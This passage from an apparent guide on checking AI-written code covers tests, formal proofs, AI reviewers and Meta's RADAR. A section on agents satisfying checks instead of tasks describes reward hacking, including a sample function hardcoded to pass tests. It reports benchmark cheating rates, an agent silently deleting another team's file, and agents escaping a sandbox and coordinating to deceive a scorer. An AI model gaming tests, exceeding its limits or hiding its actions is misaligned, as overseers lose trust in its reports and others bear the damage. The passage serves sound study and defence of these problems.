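Holding people accountable for the result can also make them check it more carefully. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. They propose audits in which developers must explain their AI-written work without AI help, though nobody has yet shown that such audits reduce faults. Accountability also adds to the reviewer's workload. A developer interviewed for *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption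 in Software Engineering* (2026) felt obliged to read the output line by line because "I'm accountable for it", and found that AI had made the work harder.

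## Checking with tests and with proofs

Running the code on the right example exposes some faults that reviewers overlook. A team can rerun its tests after every change with little effort, but somebody has to think of the examples first. A formal proof covers every possible input, but only for properties that somebody has written down precisely.

### What a passing test shows

Suppose the online shop starts selling gift vouchers, and an assistant writes a function that works out what a customer still has to pay, along with a test:

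```python
def amount_due(total, voucher):
    return total - voucher

def test_voucher():
    assert amount_due(30, 10) == 20
```

The word `assert` makes the test fail unless the statement after it is true. This test passes, so the function is correct for a 30-euro order and a 10-euro voucher, and probably for a 40-euro order too. But if a customer uses the same voucher on an 8-euro order, the function returns −2, and the shop may end up paying the customer. A second test exposes the fault:

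```python
def test_voucher_larger_than_order():
    assert amount_due(8, 10) == 0
```

To repair the function, the assistant can make it return `max(total - voucher, 0)`, which is the difference or zero, whichever is larger.

Orders of up to 1,000 euros and vouchers of up to 100 euros give about 101,000 combinations in whole euros. The original function gets 5% of them wrong, and the first test tried only one. Many teams measure coverage, the share of lines that run during the tests. This would not have exposed the error, because the function's single line runs in the first test, giving 100% coverage from the start.

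### When one assistant writes both the code and the tests

A more serious problem arises when the assistant misunderstands the request. Suppose the shop's vouchers pay for goods but not for delivery. A customer orders 8 euros of goods with 5 euros for delivery, and uses a 10-euro voucher. The customer should pay 5 euros, but the assistant overlooks the rule, subtracts the voucher from the full 13 euros and arrives at 3.

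If the same assistant then writes the tests, it will probably base the expected results on the same misreading. Its test expects 3 euros, the code returns 3 and the test passes. This shows only that the code and the test agree. When somebody later corrects the code, the test will fail, which makes the correction look like the mistake.

Human developers who test their own code can make the same error. It is easier to overlook with an assistant, because a change that arrives with twenty passing tests looks thoroughly checked. Some tests cannot fail when first written, because the assistant ran the code and copied its output into the test as the expected result.

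### Checking the tests themselves

For a bug fix, the cheapest precaution is to run the new test on the old code:

1. Restore the code from before the fix, but keep the new test.
2. Run the test. It must fail, and for the expected reason (here, a result of −2 instead of 0).
3. Put the fix back and run the test again. It must now pass.

A script can run these steps on every bug fix, so they take the developer almost no time. They are less useful for a new feature, because any test of a function that doesn't exist yet will fail on the old code.

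Mutation testing works for new code as well. A tool plants small faults in the code, one at a time, and runs the tests after each. If all the tests still pass, none of them checks the part that the tool changed. For the repaired voucher function, the tool might plant these three faults:

| Planted fault | Result for a 30-euro order (should be 20) | Result for an 8-euro order (should be 0) |
|---|---|---|
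| `+` instead of `-` | 40 | 18 |
| `min` instead of `max` | 0 | −2 |
| `1` instead of `0` | 20 | 1 |

The first test catches the first two faults but not the third. A team with only this test would learn that nothing checks the lower limit.

But mutation testing can't reveal missing code. The original function had no lower limit for the tool to alter. If the tool replaced the minus sign with a plus or a multiplication sign, the first test would catch both, but the function would still be wrong. The method also takes a lot of computing time. If a test suite takes five minutes and the tool plants 500 faults, running the whole suite for each takes about 42 hours, so it makes sense to mutate only the lines that a change touches.

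In property-based testing, the developer writes a general rule instead of individual examples, and a tool checks it against many generated inputs. For vouchers, the rule could be that the amount due is never below zero and never above the order total. If the tool picked combinations evenly at random, 100 tries would have a 99.4% chance of exposing the original fault. Many such tools then search for the simplest input that breaks the rule, here an order of 0 euros and a voucher of 1.

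The rule alone is too weak, because a function that always returned a price of zero would satisfy it, so the tests also need a few ordinary examples. Random inputs are also unlikely to hit rare faults. If only one of the 101,000 combinations went wrong, a run of 100 random tests would have about a one in a thousand chance of finding it.

None of these methods reliably catches the mistake about delivery, because they all depend on what whoever wrote the tests believes the code should do. The best remedy is for someone else to write some of the tests from the specification, before looking at the code. A colleague who reads that vouchers don't cover delivery will expect 5 euros, and the test will fail. This takes more of people's time than the other methods, so it suits rules where a mistake would have serious consequences. It also requires a clear specification, because if the request never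 mentions delivery, the colleague may make the same wrong guess as the assistant.

### Agents that satisfy the check instead of the task

An agent can also make the tests pass without solving the problem. After seeing both voucher tests, it might write:

```python
def amount_due(total, voucher):
    if total == 8 and voucher == 10:
        return 0
    return total - voucher
```

Both tests pass, but a 9-euro order still produces a negative amount. Researchers call this reward hacking. The term comes from reinforcement learning, and the US standards agency NIST explains that models trained this way can converge on unintended solutions that earn a high reward. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a report for the campaign group MIRI, describes passing tests as a proxy for working code. Training that rewards passing tests can also reinforce ways of passing them with code that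 doesn't work. A plain-language summary of *Reward Hacking Benchmark* reports that models trained more intensively in reasoning reliably found such shortcuts, and that confusion about the task was not the cause.

In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave agents programming problems in an environment where the agents could easily special-case the expected answers or edit the test files. The researchers looked for cheating using hidden tests, a program that detected edits to test files, and a language model that judged the code. The language model judge was highly effective in clear cases, and the hidden tests improved detection only slightly. Honest mistakes can also fail hidden tests, so a failure doesn't prove that the agent cheated. A maintainer who only wants to keep bad code out can still use hidden tests, because the code is unacceptable either way.

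Agents can also find answers they are not supposed to have. In past evaluations, NIST found that agents had solved some benchmark tasks, including some from SWE-bench Verified, with information that would not have been available in the situation the test was meant to imitate. This is mainly a problem for benchmark scores, because a team that asks for a bug fix will usually be glad if the agent finds a published one.

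The widest recent comparison is Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup launched on 1 December 2026. It gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, the scenarios cover 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. These are some of the results:

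| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The percentages cover more than faked test results, because Gray Swan counted three kinds of behavior as cheating: tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one run, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of build files. It deleted a roughly 9-gigabyte file that another team was still using and did not report it.

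Small differences between models mean little, since the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The gap between the top and bottom of the table, though, is far too large to be due to chance. Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, but says it pays for the public ones itself.

The percentages come from scenarios that had to include a way to cheat in order to measure cheating, and many ordinary tasks may not include one. A model that cheated in 4% of these runs could cheat far less often in a team's routine work, or more often if the team's tests are easy to game.

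Nobody seems to have measured how often coding agents tamper with tests in everyday use. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collected 3,607 user reports of misbehaving agents, and a language model classified 45 of them as test tampering. The site has not verified the reports, and it has no count of the sessions in which nothing went wrong.

A team can make cheating harder by restoring its own copies of the test files before each run, so an agent's edits have no effect. A few tests the agent never sees, or a property-based test with fresh inputs, would catch the special-cased voucher function. These precautions depend on keeping the agent away from the tests, which is not always easy. In July 2026, according to Faisal, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing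 AI models. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board while looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer.

### Proving that code meets a specification

Formal verification is a mathematical proof that code meets a written specification. The voucher function, leaving delivery aside, could have this one:

- If the voucher is worth no more than the order, the amount due is the order total minus the voucher.
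- If the voucher is worth more than the order, the amount due is zero.

The repaired function returns the larger of the difference and zero. In the first case the difference is zero or more, so the function returns it. In the second case the difference is negative, so the function returns zero. Every order falls under one of the two cases, so the proof covers all 101,000 combinations and any larger amounts. The same proof fails for the original function, which returns a negative number in the second case.

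For real programs, the author writes the proof in a formal language such as Lean or Rocq. A program called a proof checker verifies each step by fixed rules and rejects any that doesn't follow, so nobody has to trust the author. This suits language models well, because a failed proof attempt wastes computing time but lets no error through.

People who use the result need to read only the specification. The security firm zkSecurity illustrates this with the addition instruction of Ethereum's virtual machine, the program that runs code on the Ethereum blockchain. The specification defines what the sum should be and how the machine's memory changes. The Lean proof below it is 20 lines of "cryptic code" that only the checker has to process.

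### The proofs for 123 libraries

Until recently, formal verification took too much work for most teams. Verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries.

The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that feeds software huge numbers of generated inputs and records any crashes. This testing, called fuzzing, needs a small program that passes each input to the library. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports proofs for 239 of these programs that, for any input under 64 megabytes, the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. Fuzzing cannot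 establish this because there are too many possible inputs to try. Claude also found bugs undetected for years, and in some cases patched them before completing the proof.

The proofs cover only the parts of each library that the test programs use, running in a single thread. They also assume a mathematical model of Linux on a RISC-V chip, while most desktop computers and servers use x86 chips. Above all, they don't show that a library produces the right output. An image library that turned every photo upside down could still satisfy the specification, as long as it never crashed.

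This weakens the comparison with seL4. The seL4 proof established that the kernel's code behaves as a detailed specification requires, which is much harder to prove than the absence of crashes. Multiplying seL4's 20 person-years by 123 libraries, which gives 2,460 person-years, therefore overstates the effort saved. Even so, the project automated a kind of work that had needed years of specialist effort, and did so for more than a hundred libraries.

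The proofs are also far too long for anyone to read. Smith (2026) puts their length at 180 million lines in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, while Keles (2026) puts it at a billion in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*. Depierre considers 400 lines an hour the limit for careful review, and at that rate even 180 million lines would take 450,000 hours to read.

Similar work has begun for x86. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof that covers a complete compiled program running on Linux. The security company Zellic and its partner V12 believe it is the first such proof published. They produced it using leading AI models with guidance from human experts. Because the proof is about the compiled program, it holds even if the compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, has a bug.

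### Checking the specification

A proof does not help if the specification is wrong. The two-line specification for vouchers doesn't mention delivery. If an agent applies the voucher to a total that includes the delivery charge, the checker will accept the proof, and the shop will still charge 3 euros instead of 5. An agent that writes the specification as well as the code and the proof can put the same misunderstanding into all three.

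Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that proofs have become easier to produce, so the bottleneck has moved to writing specifications, modelling the system and choosing assumptions. They work for a company that sells verification services, but the voucher example supports their point. In one case they discuss, Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had Claude Opus 5.5 translate part of the company's software into formal languages. A couple of short prompts led to 16 pull requests that fixed bugs, including some that depended on the timing of events. Tolmach and Klaus welcome this as a way to find bugs, but they don't think it settles whether the code is correct. Keles is also optimistic about formal verification, but has little confidence in a system just because it is called "formally verified", partly because people mean very different things by the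 phrase.

The person responsible for the code therefore has to check whether the specification describes what the users need. This can be much quicker than reading the code, although the specification of a large system may be long and technical. As with tests, a reviewer can try the specification on a few orders worked out by hand, including one with delivery, and ask whether an obviously bad program would satisfy it. The rule that the amount due lies between zero and the order total fails this check, because a function that always returns zero satisfies it.

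Formal verification is most useful where people can state exactly what the code must do and a fault would cause serious harm, as in code that handles payments, access rights or files from strangers. It helps little in deciding whether a checkout page is easy to use.

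## Checking with a second AI

A second language model can review a change without anyone first writing tests or a specification, and each review costs a few cents. AI reviewers find real faults, but in a November 2026 experiment even the best one accepted 45% of the wrong patches it reviewed. They also report faults that don't exist, which developers spend time dismissing.

### What an AI reviewer receives and returns

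An AI reviewer is a language model that examines a code change. It receives the change, and often the issue behind it and the rest of the codebase. Some reviewers can only read, while others can also run commands and write tests. A reviewer that can run commands might check the shop's refund function by searching for the code that stores discounts, then test a refund for a discounted mug and find that the function refunds 10 euros instead of 8.

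The AI reviewer comments on particular lines, sometimes with replacement code that the developer can accept directly, or gives a pass-or-fail verdict that can block a merge. Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck* that Anthropic launched a set of code review agents in November 2026. Meta uses AI review as one part of a larger system. In a survey described by Kerner (2026) in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, 47% of respondents said their organizations rely on agents to review code the same agents wrote.

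An AI reviewer can miss a fault or raise a false alarm about good code. Making it stricter usually reduces misses but adds false alarms. A reviewer that rejected every change would never miss a fault, but it would be useless because it would also block all the good code.

### How false alarms use up the time saved

In the time account's example with imperfect checking, the human reviewer misses a fault in six of every 100 changes. If an AI reviewer finds three of those six faults, the team can repair each one before the merge in one hour instead of ten. That saves 540 minutes per fault, or 1,620 minutes per 100 changes.

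Now suppose a developer needs five minutes to investigate and dismiss each false alarm. With one false alarm per change, that takes 500 minutes and the team still saves 1,120. With three per change, the saving shrinks to 120 minutes, and with four the team loses 380. The break-even point is:

False alarms per change = extra faults caught per change × (K − r) / minutes per false alarm

Here the break-even is 0.03 × 540 / 5, or about 3.2 false alarms per change. If an escaped defect takes up two hours instead of ten, the break-even falls to 0.36, or about one false alarm in every three changes. The same reviewer can therefore be worth using on payment code but not on an internal page.

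### The Linux kernel's dispute over an AI reviewer

Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, have argued publicly about AI code review. Their AI reviewer, Sashiko, uses Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to check every patch sent to the main kernel mailing list, according to its announcement (quoted in Stoakes, 2026, *Re: Introduce Sashiko*). In March 2026, the memory-management maintainer Andrew Morton proposed requiring patch authors to respond to Sashiko's feedback. LWN's *The role of LLMs in patch review* reports that Lorenzo Stoakes and other maintainers objected.

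Morton cited a hit rate of about 60% on actual bugs for Sashiko. Stoakes replied that this was the rate per review, not per comment (Exelbierd, 2026, *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?*). If each of 100 reviews contained four comments, and 60 of the reviews included one real bug, the hit rate per review would be 60%, but only 60 of the 400 comments, or 15%, would be right. Sashiko's developers put its false positives "well within 20 percent range", according to a news report reposted as *Sashiko*, but they based this on limited manual checks and called most of the false positives a gray area.

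A correct comment can also burden a developer with faults that somebody else introduced. Exelbierd found that most Sashiko reviews stay with the code the developer changed, but those that go beyond it often contain several comments about other code, as LWN's *Exelbierd* summarizes.

Individual developers have reported good experiences with Sashiko. pbonzini (2026) wrote in *Everyone insane or what?* that most colleagues found its false-positive rate acceptable, and that it had found six things worth changing in one series of patches, including a few small bugs. calvinowens (2026) said in *Neat* that it caught an obvious case they had missed but also proposed confusing solutions. calvinowens often learned something from rejecting false alarms, but could see why someone short of time would not want to.

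### Patches that look right but are wrong

*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) provides the most detailed recent measurement of both kinds of error. The researchers collected 90 patches that agents had written for Django, a Python framework for websites. All 90 had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, but the researchers classed 55 as wrong, nearly all for failing a stricter set of tests. Three Claude 5.5 models each reviewed every patch at low, medium and high effort, making 810 reviews.

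The reviewer received the issue and the codebase with the patch applied. It could run commands and write tests, but had no access to the internet, the stricter tests or the official fix. Its instructions were to reject a patch only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that mattered.

| Model | Effort | Wrong patches accepted | Correct patches rejected | Average cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
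| Opus 5.5 | Low | 67% | 6% | $0.044 |
| Opus 5.5 | Medium | 47% | 6% | $0.095 |
| Opus 5.5 | High | 45% | 6% | $0.120 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Low | 65% | 6% | $0.023 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Medium | 60% | 9% | $0.027 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | High | 49% | 9% | $0.047 |
| Haiku 5.5 | Low | 78% | 6% | $0.002 |
| Haiku 5.5 | Medium | 64% | 20% | $0.004 |
| Haiku 5.5 | High | 51% | 11% | $0.008 |

Every model caught more wrong patches at high effort than at low effort, although the difference for Sonnet narrowly missed the researchers' threshold for significance. For Opus, nearly all of the improvement came between low and medium effort. The price hardly matters, because the most expensive setting costs as much as three seconds of a person's work at $150 an hour.

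Such a reviewer only moderately raises the share of accepted patches that are correct. If one patch in six is wrong, about 83% are correct without review, compared with about 91% of those that Opus accepts at medium effort.

The models often described a patch's defect in their feedback but accepted the patch anyway. They accepted wrong patches in 290 of the 810 reviews. In 111 of those 290, the feedback described the defect that made the patch wrong, and in another 64 it described part of it. A team that reads only the verdict will miss these warnings.

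Some of these acceptances may have been reasonable. A language model compared the stricter tests with the issues. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, it judged that the issue did not require what the failing test checked. It found a clear requirement for only six, and Opus at medium or high effort accepted one of those. The 45% to 78% range therefore probably overstates how often the models miss faults that matter, but six patches are too few to give a better estimate. The false-alarm rates may also be too high, because 18 of the 27 rejections of correct patches pointed to a real defect that is also in the official fix.

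Two of the three researchers work for Trust My Bot, whose software has an AI review every code change before it is merged. They nevertheless conclude that no setting makes an AI reviewer reliable enough at blocking faulty changes, and that it should complement tests.

### Shared blind spots

Suppose the model that writes the code misses 20% of possible faults, and the model that reviews it also misses 20%. If their misses are independent, only 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of faults get past both. If both miss the same faults, 20% get through and the review adds nothing. The value of the review depends on how often the reviewer misses faults that the writer has already missed, which the reviewer's overall miss rate doesn't show.

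Models trained on similar text are likely to miss some of the same errors. For example, if the reviewing model also treats stored times as UTC by default, it will probably approve the assistant's faulty conversion of the shop's order times.

In Shen and colleagues' results, Opus at medium effort accepted 26 of the 55 wrong patches, and Haiku at high effort accepted 28. Both models accepted 21 of the same patches, compared with about 13 expected if their decisions had been independent. Part of this overlap may come from patches that were counted as wrong but that both models were right to accept.

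Zietsman (2026) tested the role of missing knowledge in three small experiments in March 2026. Each used five Python functions with one planted bug per function, and each model reviewed every function five times. The first experiment used textbook mistakes, such as a search loop that stops too early, and Claude found all five every time.

The bugs in the second experiment broke the conventions of a particular field. Claude found three of the five bugs in every run, apparently because the code still contained hints, and a fourth in four of the five runs. It never found the fifth, which was in a function that estimated interest rates by drawing a straight line between known values, while the bond market's convention uses logarithms. In all five runs, Claude raised a concern about sorting instead and declared the function correct.

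Zietsman's third experiment used four code review products from different companies, two of them running Claude models. One function swapped the fuel reserves that jet and piston aircraft must carry. Gemini flagged the error in every run, but the other three never did, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's output said each time that the swapped values were correct. None of the four ever flagged a violation of a rule about which medical codes can be a main diagnosis.

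Detection therefore ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on how much unstated knowledge the bug involved. The experiments can't show how common such failures are in practice, because they used only 15 functions, with bugs chosen to test this idea. They do show that an AI reviewer can confidently approve code on the basis of a wrong rule. They also suggest that stating conventions in the functions' descriptions could help. Zietsman had to redo the second experiment because the original descriptions had stated them, which let the reviewer compare the code with the rule.

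### Whether a different model helps

Using a different model as the reviewer should reduce the overlap, but controlled comparisons suggest that the reviewer's ability matters at least as much. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) used 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6 with a total of 150 planted errors. A third of the pieces were code, and the rest were tutorials and presentation scripts. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two separate reviews by Claude.

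Those results are among the best for each combination. The mixed pairs ranged from 45% to 57%, and Claude alone ranged from 30% to 43%. The mixed pair was not clearly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a stronger reviewer rather than from using two different models. The two models also tended to miss the same errors. Claude's review found 56 errors and GPT-5.4's found 64. If their misses were independent, together they would have found about 96 different errors, but they found 85. A program matched the findings to the planted errors and nobody checked its matches, so the exact numbers are uncertain.

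A weaker reviewer can make code worse if the team applies its corrections automatically. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on 116 programming-contest problems. One model wrote a solution, then the same model or the other one reviewed it without running it and returned a final version. The table shows the share of solutions that passed hidden tests.

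| Writer | No review | Reviewed by Claude | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

When Claude reviewed GPT-5.5's solutions, it repaired 26 and broke 5. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's, it repaired 3 and broke 13. In one case, it replaced a working method for finding medians with one that failed. The prompt required a complete program even when nothing was wrong, which may have encouraged such rewrites. A reviewer that only comments can't break code this way, and rerunning the tests after each correction would catch much of the damage.

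### Adoption is not the same as correctness

*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) covers 278,790 review conversations in 300 open-source projects. Developers adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions from AI reviewers, compared with 56.5% of those from people. But AI reviewers made 88,011 suggestions and people made only 25,673, so each group contributed about 14,500 adopted suggestions. Developers did not adopt about 73,000 of the AI reviewers' suggestions and about 11,000 of those from people.

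Not all of the 83% of AI suggestions that went unadopted were mistaken. The researchers examined 383 unadopted suggestions that had received a reply. The suggested code was incorrect in 28.7% of cases, and in 24.0% the developer had fixed the problem in another way. If an AI reviewer points out that the shop's refund function ignores discounts, and the developer fixes this by calling an existing function, the suggestion counts as unadopted even though the reviewer found a real fault. In another 16.4%, the change was unnecessary or someone had already made it.

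Adoption doesn't prove that a suggestion was right, either. A developer may accept a harmless change of wording, or a faulty correction that looks plausible. Adopted AI suggestions tended to make code slightly longer and more complex, while people's tended to make it slightly simpler. Almost all of the AI reviews in this study were of code submitted by people, so the adoption rates are weak evidence of how well AI reviewers check agents' work.

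When people reviewed AI-generated code, their conversations took 11.8% more rounds than when they reviewed human-written code. In one conversation about AI-generated code, an agent added to the reviewer's work by offering to move part of a change into a separate pull request, then replying that it could not create one when the reviewer asked where it was.

In *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026) found 248,641 pull requests written by AI agents that had at least one AI review, or 8.8% of the agent pull requests in their data. The same product wrote and reviewed the change in 208,145 of these, and a different product reviewed it in 45,269, with some pull requests in both groups. Three of the four products they compared left about 60% more comments, on average, on their own pull requests than on those of other products. These averages don't suggest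 that the products were lenient with their own work, but a small number of pull requests with many comments account for most of the difference.

The dataset can't show whether review by the product that wrote the code catches fewer faults than review by a different product, because nobody checked whether the comments were right. Code written and reviewed by the same product may also involve different models, since one product may offer several, and two products may use the same model.

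AI review does not seem to have relieved human reviewers much so far. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at Microsoft. Those who used AI for review did not report less difficulty keeping up with the volume of pull requests. Developers with the heaviest load may be the most likely to use it, which could hide a benefit. The paper recommends that developers work through an AI review before they submit a change, so that they deal with the false alarms before a colleague sees the code.

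### Which faults still need a person

No AI reviewer in these studies was reliable enough to be the only check on an important change. How far a team can rely on one depends mainly on whether the model's input includes the information that reveals the fault.

| Kind of fault | What to expect from a second AI |
|---|---|
| Textbook mistakes, such as a loop that stops one step early | Usually finds them |
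| Code that contradicts a written rule | Often finds them if it receives the rule, with some false alarms |
| Subtle faults in a change that passes its tests | Finds some, so useful as an extra check |
| Code that should be there but is missing | Misses most |
| Violations of a rule that nobody has written down | May approve them with confidence |
| A change that solves the wrong problem or doesn't fit the design | A person has to judge |

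The entry on missing code is based on errors that Song planted. A single review by Claude or GPT-5.4 found about half of the factual errors, but only about a fifth of the cases where a needed function was missing. A second AI is therefore more likely to notice a wrong calculation in the refund function than a missing check against refunding the same mug twice.

A person has to write down the unwritten rules, but often only once. If the maintainer adds "order times are in local time" to the description of the shop's order records, an AI reviewer that reads the description can check later changes against that rule.

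## Deciding how much checking each change gets

Developers who use agents produce more code than their colleagues can read carefully. Adams and colleagues report that at Meta, the lines of code in each change that a person merged rose 105.9% in a year, and the number of changes per developer rose 51%. Together these imply roughly three times as many lines per developer. Agents account for over 80% of the growth in the number of changes. Reviewers got to a smaller share of changes within 24 hours, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting.

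The 2026 LeadDev survey in which 47% said their organizations let agents review their own code suggests that many other companies have the same problem. Kerner reports that 45% of the 377 engineers and engineering leaders surveyed in the US and Europe named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. Since adopting AI, 38% had seen reviews get slower and 25% had seen them get faster. CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, benefits if companies see review as a bottleneck.

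Most respondents (82%) said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code. But 58% said they understood the intent of this code without understanding every detail, and 11% mostly checked that it ran and passed its tests. Most respondents (68%) also said reviewers don't consistently know which changes need closer scrutiny.

### How the cost falls on curl's maintainers

A company gains from faster coding and also pays for the review. In an open-source project, maintainers may have to review a change from a stranger who spent almost no time on it. Robertson (2026), in *Who reviews the patch AI helped write?*, gives the example of a patch that takes five minutes to draft with AI but takes a maintainer half an hour just to decide what to test.

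The curl project shows how the work of checking can build up. curl is a tool and code library for transferring data over the internet. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, estimates in *The pressure*, on daniel.haxx.se, that it has some thirty billion installations. The project used to pay for reports of security flaws, and more than 15% of the reports were correct. In 2025 that share fell below 5%, largely because people sent in flaws that AI had made up. The maintainers then had to examine more than twenty reports for each real flaw, up from fewer than seven. They stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026.

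From about March, the reports were mostly accurate, and the workload grew further. By late spring, they were arriving at twice the 2025 rate. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, a talk from October, Stenberg (2026) estimated that each report takes hours to days of work and noted that better reports take longer. The reports also rarely contain a fix. More accurate AI output therefore did not reduce the maintainers' workload, because they have to assess each real flaw, repair it and publish a notice.

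Security reports also took time away from reviewing code. The maintainers refused all security reports throughout July, which let them review pull requests that had been waiting (Stenberg, 2026, *What the bliss taught us*). The number of AI-assisted pull requests also rose steeply in the autumn, and Stenberg suspects that some contributors don't understand the change their agent made (*Daniel's week*, 24 October 2026). The project now limits each contributor to two open pull requests at a time, whether or not they use AI.

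The new contributors are also a benefit. According to Stenberg's *Daniel's week* of 5 December 2026, curl merged code from more people in 2026 than in any earlier year. AI tools help review the code, but a maintainer still approves every contribution.

The project has also begun to allocate its attention by risk. Since 26 October, reporters have had to post flaws of low or medium severity publicly, where anyone can help assess and fix them, while the security team handles only serious ones in private. This gives attackers slightly more time to use the minor flaws, which Stenberg (2026) accepts in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* because "at least these problems are not terrible".

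### How Meta's RADAR approves changes

Meta lets software approve some changes without a human reviewer. Its system, RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), handles changes by people as well as by AI. Slightly simplified, a change goes through six steps:

1. **Origin.** RADAR sorts changes by whether they come from a person, a fixed-rule codemod, a codemod that uses a language model, or a RACER runbook (a prepared prompt for a routine chore). Changes from an approved fixed-rule codemod skip the risk score and the AI review.
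2. **Eligibility.** A runbook needs a 60-day record with no production incidents, few reverts and few human rejections. A human author must, among other things, belong to a team that answers for outages. RADAR leaves out open-source code and code covered by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US law on financial reporting.
3. **Risk score.** A model estimates how likely the change is to cause an incident. By default, a person's change qualifies only if it is among the safest 5%. The limit is the safest 20% for most AI sources and the safest 50% for runbooks with a good safety record.
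4. **AI review.** A language model reads the change and looks for signs of safety, such as removed dead code, and signs of risk, such as a logic error or a possible SQL injection. It must rate its confidence at 8 out of 10 or higher, and a single sign of risk rules out automatic approval.
5. **Automatic checks.** Builds, tests and similar programs check the change by fixed rules, so a favorable AI review can't make up for a failure here.
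6. **Landing.** An AI-written change lands (goes into the shared codebase) after a delay in which a person can still reject it. A person's change can land at once and get its review afterwards, or skip review if it meets stricter criteria.

A change that fails a step goes to a human reviewer. If the online shop used RADAR, a change that deletes an unused function would probably be merged without human review, while a new delivery rule would probably go to a person because it changes how the business works.

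People's changes face the strictest limit. A runbook makes the same kind of change hundreds of times and builds up a record, whereas a person may fix a typo and rewrite the payment code on the same day. Meta also caps how many changes a runbook can land per day, and bars runbooks with "test" in their name so that nobody automates changes to the test system without human oversight.

These limits are based on rankings, so "the safest 50%" doesn't guarantee any particular level of safety. If all of Meta's changes became riskier, the safest half would still fall within that limit unless Meta adjusted the cutoff.

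### Testing RADAR's results

RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes by the time of the study and landed 331,720 of them, or 62%. The changes it reviewed were reverted a third as often as other changes, and their production incident rate was one-fiftieth as high. Meta does not publish the underlying rates.

Much of the difference comes from RADAR selecting the changes least likely to cause trouble. Adams and colleagues illustrate the risk score with a setting that flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The flagged changes would cause incidents at six times the average rate and the rest at 0.44 times, a 13.5-fold difference before any review. RADAR also filters by track record and content, so selection could account for most or all of the fiftyfold difference.

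The rates also count every change that RADAR reviewed, including the 38% it did not land. If the comparison group contains only landed changes, and all the incidents came from changes that RADAR landed, the incident rate per landed change would be about 1/31 of the rate for other changes. The revert rate would be just over half the rate for other changes.

A team considering such a system needs to know what would have happened if a human had reviewed the same changes. Random assignment could show this, but Meta did not use it, and the paper says its comparison is not causal. One footnote is more useful than the headline rates because it addresses this question. Experts examined all the incidents and, if the slightly garbled wording means what it seems to, concluded that a human reviewer would have caught none of them. However, they were judging in hindsight and worked at the company that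 built the system.

Meta also relaxed one of its risk limits from the safest 25% to the safest 50% and reports that safety did not suffer. But the paper gives only one revert rate and one incident rate for the whole period, so readers can't compare the rates before and after.

According to the paper, RADAR reduced the median time from submitting a change to closing it "by over 330%", but a time can't fall by more than 100%, and the paper doesn't define the figure. The figure may mean that changes reviewed by people took 330% longer than RADAR's (4.3 times as long), which would make the reduction 77%. If it means they took 3.3 times as long, the reduction would be 70%.

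The paper also reports that changes spent 35% less time waiting for review and under review. Review is part of the total time, so this saves at most 35% of the total, which is half of a 70% saving. This limit is approximate because both figures are medians. The rest of the saving must come from elsewhere, perhaps because the changes RADAR handles are simple and need few revisions.

RADAR's record shows that a large company can land hundreds of thousands of selected changes this way without an obvious rise in failures. It provides little evidence about changes that were not selected. The results also depend on Meta's infrastructure, which includes extensive automated tests, gradual releases and monitoring that helps engineers undo a bad change quickly.

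### Three questions about a change

A smaller team has no model trained on years of incidents, but it can estimate risk by asking how bad a failure would be, how easily somebody would notice it and how easily they could undo it. The answers give a rough value for K, the later cost of an escaped defect:

K ≈ harm per hour × hours until the team notices and stops it + damage that remains

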